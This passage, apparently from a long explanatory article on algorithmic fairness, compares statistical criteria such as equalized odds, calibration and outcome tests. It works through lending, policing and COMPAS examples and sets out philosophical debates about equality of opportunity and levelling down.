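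The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as proof of fairness, but it is a weaker argument against any particular criterion, because the criterion that fails may be irrelevant. For example, men and women differ in average height, so a check on height would fail for almost any population of borrowers, whatever the bank's lending rule. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They also note that a finite list of checks can be enough for a limited purpose, such as ten checks for an auditor who cares only about the averages of ten features and combinations of those averages.

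## Can unequal error rates show that a predictor discriminates?

Unequal error rates are a good reason to investigate a predictor, but they can't show on their own that it discriminates. Hardt and colleagues proved this about their own criteria, equalized odds and equal opportunity. Both are what they call oblivious tests, which use only the joint distribution of the target, the protected attribute and the prediction or score. They described two lending scenarios that have the same joint distribution but that most people would judge differently.

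### Two scenarios with the same statistics

In Scenario I, the lender knows two things about each applicant. X₁ is a marker of group membership, such as the languages spoken at home, and adds no information about repayment beyond membership itself. X₂ is the applicant's financial record, which is related to membership only through repayment. Repayers in the two groups therefore have similar records, and so do defaulters. A score that uses only the record satisfies equalized odds. But one group repays more often, so the lender can predict better by adding points for belonging to it. Hardt and colleagues consider this "profiling".

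In Scenario II, the lender knows each applicant's wealth, X₃. The groups differ in wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, so the best score is wealth itself. This score treats equally wealthy people alike, so it does not seem directly discriminatory, yet it violates equalized odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender would have to lower the scores of the richer group's members, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

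Hardt, Price and Srebro gave both scenarios specific formulas to show that the statistics can match exactly. They assumed that the groups are equally large and let A and Y take the values 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. In the formulas, "noise" is a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Features | X₁ = A; X₂ = Y + noise | X₃ = a + 1 + noise with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), otherwise a − 1 + noise |
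| Repayment | Pr(Y = y ∣ A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay)) | Pr(Y = y ∣ X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2xy)) |
| Best score, R* | A + X₂ | X₃ |
| Best score under equalized odds, R̃ | X₂ | X₃ − A |

In Scenario I, 88% of one group (a = 1) and 12% of the other (a = −1) repay, so the odds of repayment are e^(2a) before the lender sees the financial record. A record of x₂ multiplies these odds by e^(2x₂), the ratio at x₂ of two normal curves centred on 1 and −1. The odds are then e^(2(a + x₂)), so the chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2R*)), where R* = a + x₂. In Scenario II, the same formula gives the chance of repayment, with wealth as R*.

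Within each group, the best score R* also has the same distribution in both scenarios. In Scenario I, it equals a + Y + noise, so it is centred on a + 1 for repayers and a − 1 for defaulters, and repayers make up 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) of the group. Wealth has this same distribution in Scenario II. The size of each group, the distribution of R* within it and the chance of repayment at each value of R* determine the joint distribution of A, R* and Y, so the two scenarios share it. Since R̃ equals R* − A in both, the joint distribution that includes R̃ is also the same.

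Suppose the lender approves everyone whose R* is above zero. It then approves 97.7% of repayers and 50% of defaulters in one group, and 50% and 2.3% in the other. An auditor would find these four rates whether the lender had used language or wealth. Every other oblivious test, including a check of calibration, would also give the same result in both scenarios. Seeing the features would not help much either, because X₃ = X₁ + X₂, so a single table with all three columns fits both scenarios. To tell them apart, the auditor has to know what the columns mean or what causes what.

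Hardt and colleagues present their criteria as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". They treat a violation as a concern to investigate, not as proof of unfairness, and they think that settling the concern requires detailed knowledge of the field.

Hardt, Price and Srebro still defend the correction in Scenario II. An uncertain score can be more strongly related to group membership than repayment is. In their construction, group membership has a correlation of 0.76 with repayment and 0.83 with the best score. Subtracting points for membership compensates for this excess, at the lender's expense.

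An investigation should also start by checking whether the gap is just noise from a small group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a statistical test suited to each group's size.

### What causal assumptions add

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) deliberately avoided causal assumptions, but Hardt used them with other co-authors in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017). They draw a causal graph, with arrows from causes to their direct effects, and call a variable "resolving" if group membership affects it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory.

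In a dispute about admissions at Berkeley, the college had admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department they did slightly better than men. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination. A predictor shows "unresolved discrimination" if a path of arrows in the causal graph leads from group membership to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable.

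This definition can distinguish the two scenarios. In Scenario II, membership affects the best score only through wealth, so the score passes if wealth is resolving. In Scenario I, membership also affects the best score through the languages spoken at home, and few people would call that path acceptable. The corrected score in Scenario II fails too, because subtracting points for membership creates a direct path from membership to the score.

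But the verdict depends on how somebody draws the graph and which variables they treat as resolving, and the statistics don't determine either choice. Someone who believes that discrimination caused the wealth gap will not accept wealth as resolving, and so will object to the best score in both scenarios. Even people who agree on the resolving variables still need the graph, because Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion using only the joint distribution of features, group, outcome and prediction can always detect unresolved discrimination.

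Methods for inferring a graph from data usually assume that two variables are independent only when the graph implies it. The two scenarios break this assumption. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that this should be expected, because building a predictor naturally produces independences that the graph doesn't imply. For example, the best possible score includes all the information that membership gives about repayment, so membership and repayment are independent given the score, whatever arrows the graph has.

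Kilbertus and colleagues also propose a criterion for proxies, such as a person's name or neighbourhood, because it is hard to say what changing someone's race would mean. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if changing the proxy would not affect the distribution of predictions. Suppose living in a certain neighbourhood lowers a person's income by $3,000. A lender that scores people by income could meet the criterion by adding $3,000 to residents' incomes and otherwise ignoring the address. The lender would need to know the causal effect, though, and simply comparing incomes between neighbourhoods gives the wrong figure if group membership affects both income and where people live. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions of the term based on correlations, causal effects or intentions, and concludes that no single clear definition exists.

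Another causal criterion, counterfactual fairness, comes from a 2017 paper by Matt Kusner and colleagues. As *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) explains it, an algorithm must give a person the same output as it would have given had their protected attribute been different. Testing this for a male applicant means using the income and history he would have had as a woman, rather than only changing "man" to "woman" on the application form, because sex also affects other features.

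Counterfactual fairness is too strict to distinguish the two scenarios. Nothing in either scenario causes group membership, so a counterfactually fair score must have the same distribution in both groups. The best score averages 1.76 in one group and −1.76 in the other, and the equalized odds score averages 0.76 and −0.76, so they fail in both scenarios. A lender that wanted to allow wealth to influence the score would need a version of the criterion that permits some causal paths and forbids others, and would again have to judge which paths are acceptable.

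The criterion is also difficult to check. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) notes that counterfactual probabilities usually can't be determined from the data, even when the true causal graph is known, and calculates upper and lower bounds instead. In practice, people may also disagree about the graph, and Álvarez (2026) points out in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two observers with different causal models can reach different conclusions about how far the criterion is met.

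Causal criteria are therefore most useful for making a disagreement precise. Two people arguing about a lender's error rates may find that they disagree about whether wealth is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan, and they can then discuss that question directly.

### The problem of infra-marginality

Economists had met a similar difficulty in testing human decisions for discrimination. Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, lenders may be demanding more of minority applicants. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls the outcome test one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination.

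Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain how the test can mislead. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence. Whether officers apply the same standard depends on what they do at the margin, around 10%. The problem of infra-marginality is that the success rate is an average over everyone searched, so it also depends on how far above the margin they are.

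Simoiu and colleagues also construct two cases much like the two lending scenarios. In both, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In one case, the search thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so police discriminate against red drivers. In the other, the thresholds are 30% and 25%, so police discriminate against blue drivers. To tell such cases apart, Simoiu and colleagues estimate the thresholds and the distributions of risk together, which requires assumptions about the shape of those distributions and how they vary between police departments. They applied this method to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can give misleading results in practice.

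Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extend the objection to false positive rates and other measures of error. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group 0, half the applicants repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3. In group 1, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. The lender knows these probabilities and accepts everyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5.

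| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted: repay / default | 450 / 50 | 300 / 200 |
| Refused: would repay / would default | 150 / 350 | 150 / 350 |
| True positive rate | 450 of 600 (75%) | 300 of 450 (66.7%) |
| False positive rate | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 200 of 550 (36.4%) |

Both error rates differ between the groups, although the lender applies the same standard to everyone. To raise the true positive rate in group 1 to 75%, the lender would have to accept 125 people who each have only a 30% chance of repaying, and about 88 of them would default. If it lowered the rate in group 0 instead, it would refuse about 56 people who each have a 90% chance of repaying. Either way, it would treat two people with the same chance of repaying differently because of their group.

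The objection is strongest when a decision affects only the person concerned. In a longer version of the same paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimate the risk of diabetes from the age, body mass index and race of about 15,000 American adults. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. To equalize these rates, doctors would have to skip some higher-risk people and test some lower-risk ones. Because there is no shortage of tests, skipping the higher-risk people would not benefit anyone else.

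Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the greatest total benefit violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is meant in the technical sense: exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it does not establish how large the gap between groups will be in any particular case.

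Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending from the Florida COMPAS data, in which police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They supposed that society was willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. Under that assumption, the best way to equalize false positive rates would be a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their paper swaps these two numbers, which contradicts its own discussion.) Courts would then detain some relatively low-risk white defendants and release some relatively high-risk Black defendants. Since most victims of violence know their attacker, much of the resulting harm would fall on Black communities.

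A group's false positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. Police then arrest 100 more Black people for minor drug offences, and the court releases them all because they are low-risk. If none of them would reoffend, the rate falls to 100 in 500, or 20%, although the same 100 people are still in jail.

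The argument so far is that equal treatment means using a single threshold, which assumes that a mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this assumption may be false. If detention harmed Black defendants more than white ones, for example, separate thresholds might be justified.

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) raise a political objection in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*. They argue that the idea of infra-marginality tacitly treats differences in risk between groups as legitimate, and neglects causes such as poor schools, biased employers and heavier policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but reply that the risk estimates can still be accurate and that altering the scores may not be a good remedy. Their argument assumes that people at equal risk should receive equal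 treatment today, even if the differences in risk are unjust. It also assumes that the estimates are accurate, and biased arrest records could make them inaccurate.

### The spread of risk depends on the data

The more technical reply is that a person's 60% chance of repaying depends on what the lender knows. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point themselves. A group's average risk is its base rate, whatever data the lender uses, but the spread around that average depends on the features. The table shows how results change for the same 1,000 people in group 1, with the same threshold of 0.5, as the lender's information improves.

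| What the lender knows about group 1 | Estimated chance of repaying | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 45% for everyone | 0% | 0% |
| The original data | 60% for half, 30% for half | 66.7% | 36.4% |
| Better data, which split the 60% half equally into 90% and 30% | 90% for a quarter, 30% for the rest | 50% | 4.5% |
| Everything | 100% for repayers, 0% for defaulters | 100% | 0% |

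With no useful data, the lender refuses everyone in group 1, including 450 people who would repay, while it accepts 75% of repayers in group 0. It can truthfully claim to apply one standard to all applicants. Comparing true positive rates would reveal the problem, but checking the threshold would not. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this danger and compare it to redlining, because a bank that judged people only by their neighbourhood could refuse creditworthy minority applicants even if its scores were perfectly calibrated. They recommend using all the available data. But a lender often decides which data to collect, so calling the data "available" can hide the choice that caused the harm.

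However, the table also shows that error rates are a poor measure of data quality. The false positive rate is zero when the lender knows nothing and 36.4% when it knows something. The true positive rate falls from 66.7% to 50% when the data improve, because the lender learns that half of the people it used to accept are bad risks.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use the same fact to challenge Hardt and colleagues' hope that equal error rates will encourage better data collection. They measured predictive quality by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 50% is no better than guessing. In the Florida data, this was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so the higher false positive rate for Black defendants did not come from worse predictions. When they deliberately blurred the scores of Black defendants, that group's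 false positive rate fell, and it matched the rate for white defendants once predictive quality had dropped to 57%. A developer under pressure to equalize false positive rates alone could therefore do it by discarding information. Equalized odds makes this less attractive, because blurring the scores in this way also catches fewer reoffenders.

Better prediction helps by either side's standard. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from a single threshold on people's true risks. It proves that more accurate classifiers depart less, up to a margin of error, and that this also holds within each group. An auditor who finds a gap in error rates can therefore usefully ask how accurate the predictions are for each group and what further data the lender could have collected.

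### How people judge unequal performance

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people excuse unequal performance when they think the groups really differ. The survey, which ran between November 2023 and January 2024, asked about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Of the 380 people who started, 85 finished and passed checks for speed and consistency.

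Each participant answered 28 questions, which combined seven descriptions of performance with four descriptions of the training data. The performance figures gave the accuracy of separate models trained on each race. They were equal, 10 points apart in either direction, or missing. The amount of data was equal, unspecified, or 3 or 20 times larger for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and the final systems were:

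- 88% accurate for both races;
- 83% accurate for both races;
- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models performed equally well, participants preferred the two systems with equal accuracy. When they had no information about the separate models, they rated equal accuracy at the higher level fairest. But when the separate models differed by 10 points, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it significantly higher than equal accuracy at the average level, but its lead over equal accuracy at the higher level was less certain, with p-values below 0.1 in three of four comparisons.

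Participants' ratings also depended on which race had more training data. When the race with more data had the better results, ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. Participants more clearly favoured keeping the gap when that race had the worse results. Tong and colleagues infer that people accept a gap more readily when the task seems harder for one group than when the developer seems to have collected too little data. This resembles the reply to the infra-marginality objection, which also makes the fairness of a gap depend on its cause.

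The evidence is limited. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. The statistical tests treated ratings as independent, although every participant rated all three systems. The researchers also asked about overall accuracy, not true or false positive rates, and did not tell participants how common cancer was in each group.

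Participants tended to rate a system that is 88% accurate for both races as less fair than one that keeps the accuracy gap, even though the first system is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. This result is also hard to explain as a judgement about fairness. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. Some participants may have doubted that a system could reach 88% for a group whose own model had reached only 78%.

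## Is this what equality of opportunity should mean?

Equality of opportunity was a political ideal long before the 2016 paper used the name for a condition on error rates, and philosophers disagree about what the ideal requires. The paper doesn't discuss their versions. Which version its criteria match depends mainly on what the recorded outcome Y stands for.

### Three ideals with the same name

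The least demanding version of equality of opportunity is careers open to talents. Anyone may apply for a position, and the employer must judge applicants only on qualities that matter for the job. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) equate this with deleting the protected attribute from the data. This version ignores how people got their qualifications. If prejudice keeps women out of higher education, an employer that asks men and women for the same degree still satisfies it.

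The American philosopher John Rawls asked for more. Under his fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Economists write F(u ∣ c, e) for the distribution of outcomes u among people with circumstances c and "effort" e. Effort here means everything that may justify unequal results, including talent. Rawls's principle then requires

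F(u ∣ c, e) = F(u ∣ c′, e)

for any two circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort.

Luck egalitarians believe that people's outcomes should not depend on circumstances beyond their control. Because those circumstances can also affect effort, the economist John Roemer measures effort by a person's rank among people in the same circumstances. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, years of education count as effort and sex as circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Rawls's principle gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. Roemer's gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education in their group. Bob may therefore get a worse job than Alice, although he studied for just as long.

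### Who counts as equally deserving

To apply these ideals to a predictive model, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as

u = a − d,

where a is what the person receives and d is what they deserve. Suppose a is the decision Ŷ and d is the recorded outcome Y. A repayer whom the bank refuses has an advantage of −1, a defaulter who gets a loan has +1, and everyone else has 0. If equally deserving people must have the same prospects, repayers in every group must face the same chance of refusal, and defaulters the same chance of approval. These are the two conditions of equalized odds. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for repayers, so despite its name it is further from Rawls's principle than equalized odds is.

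Heidari and colleagues fit other criteria into the same framework by changing a and d.

| Criterion | What a person deserves (d) | What a person receives (a) | Matching ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The recorded outcome, Y | The decision, Ŷ | Rawls |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision, Ŷ | Rawls |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The size of the error, (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawls |
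| Predictive parity | The prediction, Ŷ | The recorded outcome, Y | Luck egalitarian |

The law on drunk driving works the way the last row describes, odd as that row may seem at first. Only a few drunk drivers cause an accident, and which ones do is largely luck, so the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take. However, the match with Roemer's theory is loose. If a model predicts success for 35% of one group and 70% of another, a positive prediction does not correspond to the same rank in both groups.

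On this reading, equalized odds and predictive parity conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what people deserve. Equalized odds rests on the assumption that people with the same recorded outcome are equally deserving, and Heidari and colleagues warn against using it without first examining that assumption in the case at hand.

The assumption is doubtful when circumstances affect the outcome. Suppose two groups each contain 500 people with the talent and ambition to become good engineers. Good schools prepare 400 of those in group 1, but poor schools prepare only 200 of those in group 0. An employer hires 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, which satisfies both equalized odds and equal opportunity. Yet a talented person has a 64% chance of a job in group 1 and a 32% chance in group 0. This result violates Rawls's principle. The employer's hiring is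 closer to the ideal of careers open to talents, because qualified people have equal chances however they became qualified. The 2016 criteria are still stricter than that ideal in one respect. They apply to results, so a lender can fail them even if it ignores race.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari later proposed a more general principle, under which a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify inequality have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm because of a morally arbitrary trait. Equalized odds is the special case in which Y is the only feature that justifies inequality and the decision itself is the benefit, so its supporters have to defend both choices.

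Hardt and colleagues compare their method to affirmative action because it sometimes shifts people's scores according to their group. But the shift only makes up for uncertainty in the score, and it disappears as prediction improves. An employer that could identify every qualified engineer in the example would hire 200 people from group 0 and 400 from group 1, with no adjustment. This outcome would disappoint anyone who wants affirmative action to compensate for bad schools. Someone who wants only careers open to talents would object to any shift based on group.

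### Hellman's case for comparing errors

Even people who accept Y as the measure of desert can disagree about whether a gap in error rates is unfair. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) gives a qualified defence of comparing errors, which starts from the difference between belief and action. A doctor who thought it very unlikely that a baby had caught rabies from a bat still recommended treatment, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. The evidence determines what each should believe, but what they should do also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

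Hellman argues that predictive parity mainly concerns belief, whereas fairness usually concerns action. She therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If juries convicted Black defendants on weaker evidence than white defendants, they would be treating wrongful convictions of Black people as less serious. Unequal error ratios seem to reveal the same attitude. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.9/28.0) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5/47.7).

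She then concedes that this appearance is misleading. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, the error ratio would change even if courts applied the same standard as before. Infra-marginality has the same effect. The lender in the previous section accepted everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, yet had an error ratio of 0.5 in one group and 1.1 in the other.

For Hellman, unequal ratios are therefore a reason to investigate. The data may be inaccurate, for instance because arrests reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Or accurate data may carry an old injustice into a new decision. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The board's prediction may be correct, but the board makes these prisoners worse off because somebody else wronged them. Hellman calls this "compounding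 injustice".

This is a good argument for looking into the causes of a gap, but the ratio can miss serious gaps. A tool with false positive and false negative rates of 10% and 20% in one group and 30% and 60% in another has the same ratio in both, although it makes three times as many mistakes per person in the second. This difference would violate equalized odds.

The line between belief and action is also less clear than Hellman suggests. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a hypothetical case in which a score of 8 means an 80% risk of rearrest for white defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone who scores 8. At that score, 20% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black defendants are jailed needlessly. The judges have in effect applied a lower standard of evidence to Black defendants, so the failure of calibration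 leads directly to unfair treatment.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long concludes that fairness requires calibration when mistakes harm everyone equally, but never requires equal false positive rates for their own sake. Long's main argument uses the example of a lecturer who grades two sections of 30 papers each. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and 80% of the lecturer's B grades are correct in each section.

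| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, who deserved an A and got a B, complains that the lecturer was unfair to section 2. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where the lecturer would have used the same rubric. If the lecturer had graded section 1 a little more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them mistaken, Filbert would have had reason to prefer section 2, even though section 2's false positive rate would still have been much higher (40% against 15%). Long argues that nobody can complain that a gap is unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

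The argument works for Filbert because his paper would be the same in either section. A Black defendant who will not reoffend, however, may have more arrests on his record than he would have had as a white man, because police patrol his neighbourhood more heavily. He does have a reason to prefer the other group's treatment. Long would trace this complaint to biased arrest data, and thinks COMPAS probably has that problem. This is a reasonable answer, but the gap in error rates is still useful as a warning. Long agrees, and adds that a high false positive rate can do further damage when a community loses many harmless people to jail at once.

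Long also challenges the name "equality of opportunity". Suppose 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of the 150 must stay behind. A fair organiser would hold a lottery that gave everyone the same 20% chance of exclusion. (Long mistakenly gives 25%.) Equal false positive rates resemble this lottery, but the organiser knows who qualifies, whereas a lender must judge applicants by their estimated risk. This objection is strong if the lender has done its best to learn about its applicants, but weaker if its ignorance is partly its own choice.

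In another of Long's cases, a programme gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. With COMPAS scores, equalizing false positive rates would mean a stricter threshold for Black defendants than for white ones. Long thinks this is plainly wrong. A defender of equal opportunity could reply that the programme misses 48% of the white defendants it is meant to help and only 28% of the Black ones, and that it could reach more white defendants without taking money from anyone. But the case shows that equal error rates don't always favour the group that has suffered more discrimination.

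### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes a broader argument using a hypothetical case. Everyone in a population is randomly given a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the chance on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels.

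| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm treats nobody differently because of their room, and no other algorithm could predict better. Yet of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden lists, it satisfies only calibration within groups. It violates the other ten, including equalized odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and predictive parity. A single fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require it, so Hedden rejects all ten as necessary conditions. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates cannot explain these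 violations, because it arises when base rates differ and the base rates here are equal.

An obvious objection is that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not affect people's coins. Hedden grants these differences but replies that a counterexample need not be realistic. He also describes a version in which people's features do result from injustice, and chance then divides them between the rooms. Even then, the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

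According to a reply summarised on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden is right that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but his argument does not apply to most systems in use today, and the criteria might even be necessary for some of the most common ones. This seems the right objection to make, because people who worry about a credit score want to know whether a racial gap is unfair given how race affects income and schooling, and Hedden's random assignment of people to rooms removes those effects.

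His conclusion is also compatible with the 2016 method, since it concerns predictions. He separately suggests that a decision maker could respond to injustice by using different risk thresholds for different groups. A bank could therefore accept the coin argument, keep its calibrated score, and still adjust its lending decisions to satisfy equal opportunity.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, thinks that both sides of this debate misunderstand what the criteria are for. Auditors treat a criterion as necessary for fairness when they assume that any fair system will pass. Developers treat it as sufficient when they build it into a model and assume that the result is fair. Both assumptions have counterexamples. Fleisher proposes that passing or failing is only potential evidence, and that its weight depends on what people know about the system and its setting. In the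 coin example, we know exactly what causes the gap, so it is not evidence of unfairness. For COMPAS, what we know about policing makes the gap more suspicious.

Hellman, Hedden, and Hardt and colleagues all allow that a gap in rates between groups may be evidence of bias. But if the gap is only a symptom, post-processing that equalizes the rates may remove it and leave the cause in place. Fleisher notes that ordinary machine learning often achieves calibration without any fairness constraint, which makes some researchers doubt that calibration is much use for finding bias.

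### Equality by making predictions worse

Suppose a cancer test finds 90% of cancers in group 0 and 70% in group 1. A clinic could equalize these rates by ignoring some positive results in group 0. It would then miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in group 0, and nobody in group 1 would be better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down. The earlier hiring example was another case, because equalized odds only made decisions about group 0 worse.

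Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms people arbitrarily when accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine. They add that it shows too little concern for the people affected and wastes a chance to reduce real inequality. It also has little support in moral philosophy. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, so neither has a reason to welcome a change that benefits nobody. Many egalitarians also value welfare, so they can reject it too. Mittelstadt and colleagues blame the habit of measuring fairness only by the gap between groups, which leaves developers with "strict egalitarianism by default".

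The objection applies only when one group's loss does not benefit the other. If a college has a fixed number of places, a place that group 0 loses can go to someone in group 1. The objection is also more serious for equalized odds than for equal opportunity. In the earlier example of a lender with 900 majority and 100 minority applicants, equal opportunity gave the minority more loans, whereas equalized odds only took loans from the majority. Constraints can also hurt people in ways other than levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

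Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. A regulator might require the clinic to find at least 85% of cancers in every group. The clinic would keep the threshold for group 0 and lower it for group 1, which would give more healthy people follow-up tests. This avoids pointless harm, but somebody has to choose the minimum and decide how many extra tests are acceptable. If the clinic can test only a fixed number of people, more tests for group 1 mean fewer for group 0, and it still has to weigh the two groups' claims against each other.

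Heidari and colleagues discuss another standard, max-min, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. In the cancer case, the simplest form of max-min ranks levelling down and not levelling down equally, because the worst-off group has a detection rate of 70% either way. It needs a further rule to choose the option that is better for group 0 when group 1 is no worse off. It also has to count both kinds of error, because otherwise a clinic could reach 100% detection by sending everyone for treatment.

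Hardt and colleagues reply that the losses equalized odds imposes encourage better prediction, and that post-processing is a last resort, but these replies are in tension. If the clinic can improve its test, it should do so before adjusting anything. If it can't, the adjustment can't encourage improvement, at least until new data or methods appear. The burden of uncertainty also doesn't always move to the decision maker. A bank's bad predictions lower its own profit, but the clinic's bad predictions harm the patients in group 0.

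Nearly everyone in this debate prefers better prediction as the remedy. Hellman suggests letting a model use race to determine which other features matter. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and a model that accounted for this could be more accurate for both.

### What decisions do to people

Equal error rates can still lead to very unequal harm. Suppose a court detains 20% of the harmless defendants in each of two groups. If half of those detained from group 0 lose their jobs, but only a tenth of those from group 1 do, then 10% of all harmless defendants in group 0 lose a job and only 2% in group 1. Equalized odds does not capture this difference because it is based on how often defendants are detained, not on what happens to them as a result.

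Long's account of thresholds can take such differences into account. Let V be the value of each result, with TN for releasing a harmless person, FP for detaining one, TP for detaining someone who would reoffend and FN for releasing them. A court that maximizes expected value should detain people whose risk is above

p* = (V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TN − V_FP + V_TP − V_FN).

If correct decisions have a value of 0, a needless detention −3 and a mistaken release −1, the threshold for detention is 3/4. If a needless detention does twice as much harm in group 0, that group's threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%. Equalizing error rates might then move the thresholds away from those that minimize harm. Long stresses that expected value is only one way to set a threshold, because needless detention may also violate a person's rights.

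Kasy (2024) goes further, arguing in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision makers, such as profit. Kasy says researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare, both between groups and within them. The loan example is open to this criticism because the deserving applicants are the ones who would repay the bank. It makes no difference whether they would repay easily or only by skipping meals, or whether the loan would prevent an eviction or pay for a holiday.

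A test based on welfare would need far more information than an error rate, because it would depend on what happened to people after the decision and what would have happened otherwise. People also disagree about whose welfare should count. The legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes asking whether a crime prediction tool does more good than harm to a racial minority as a whole, including potential victims of crime. Hellman, who discusses his proposal, thinks the fair comparison is between the people the tool scores. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same tool, and it is hard to see how greater safety for other Black people answers the complaint of a Black defendant whom a court has wrongly detained.

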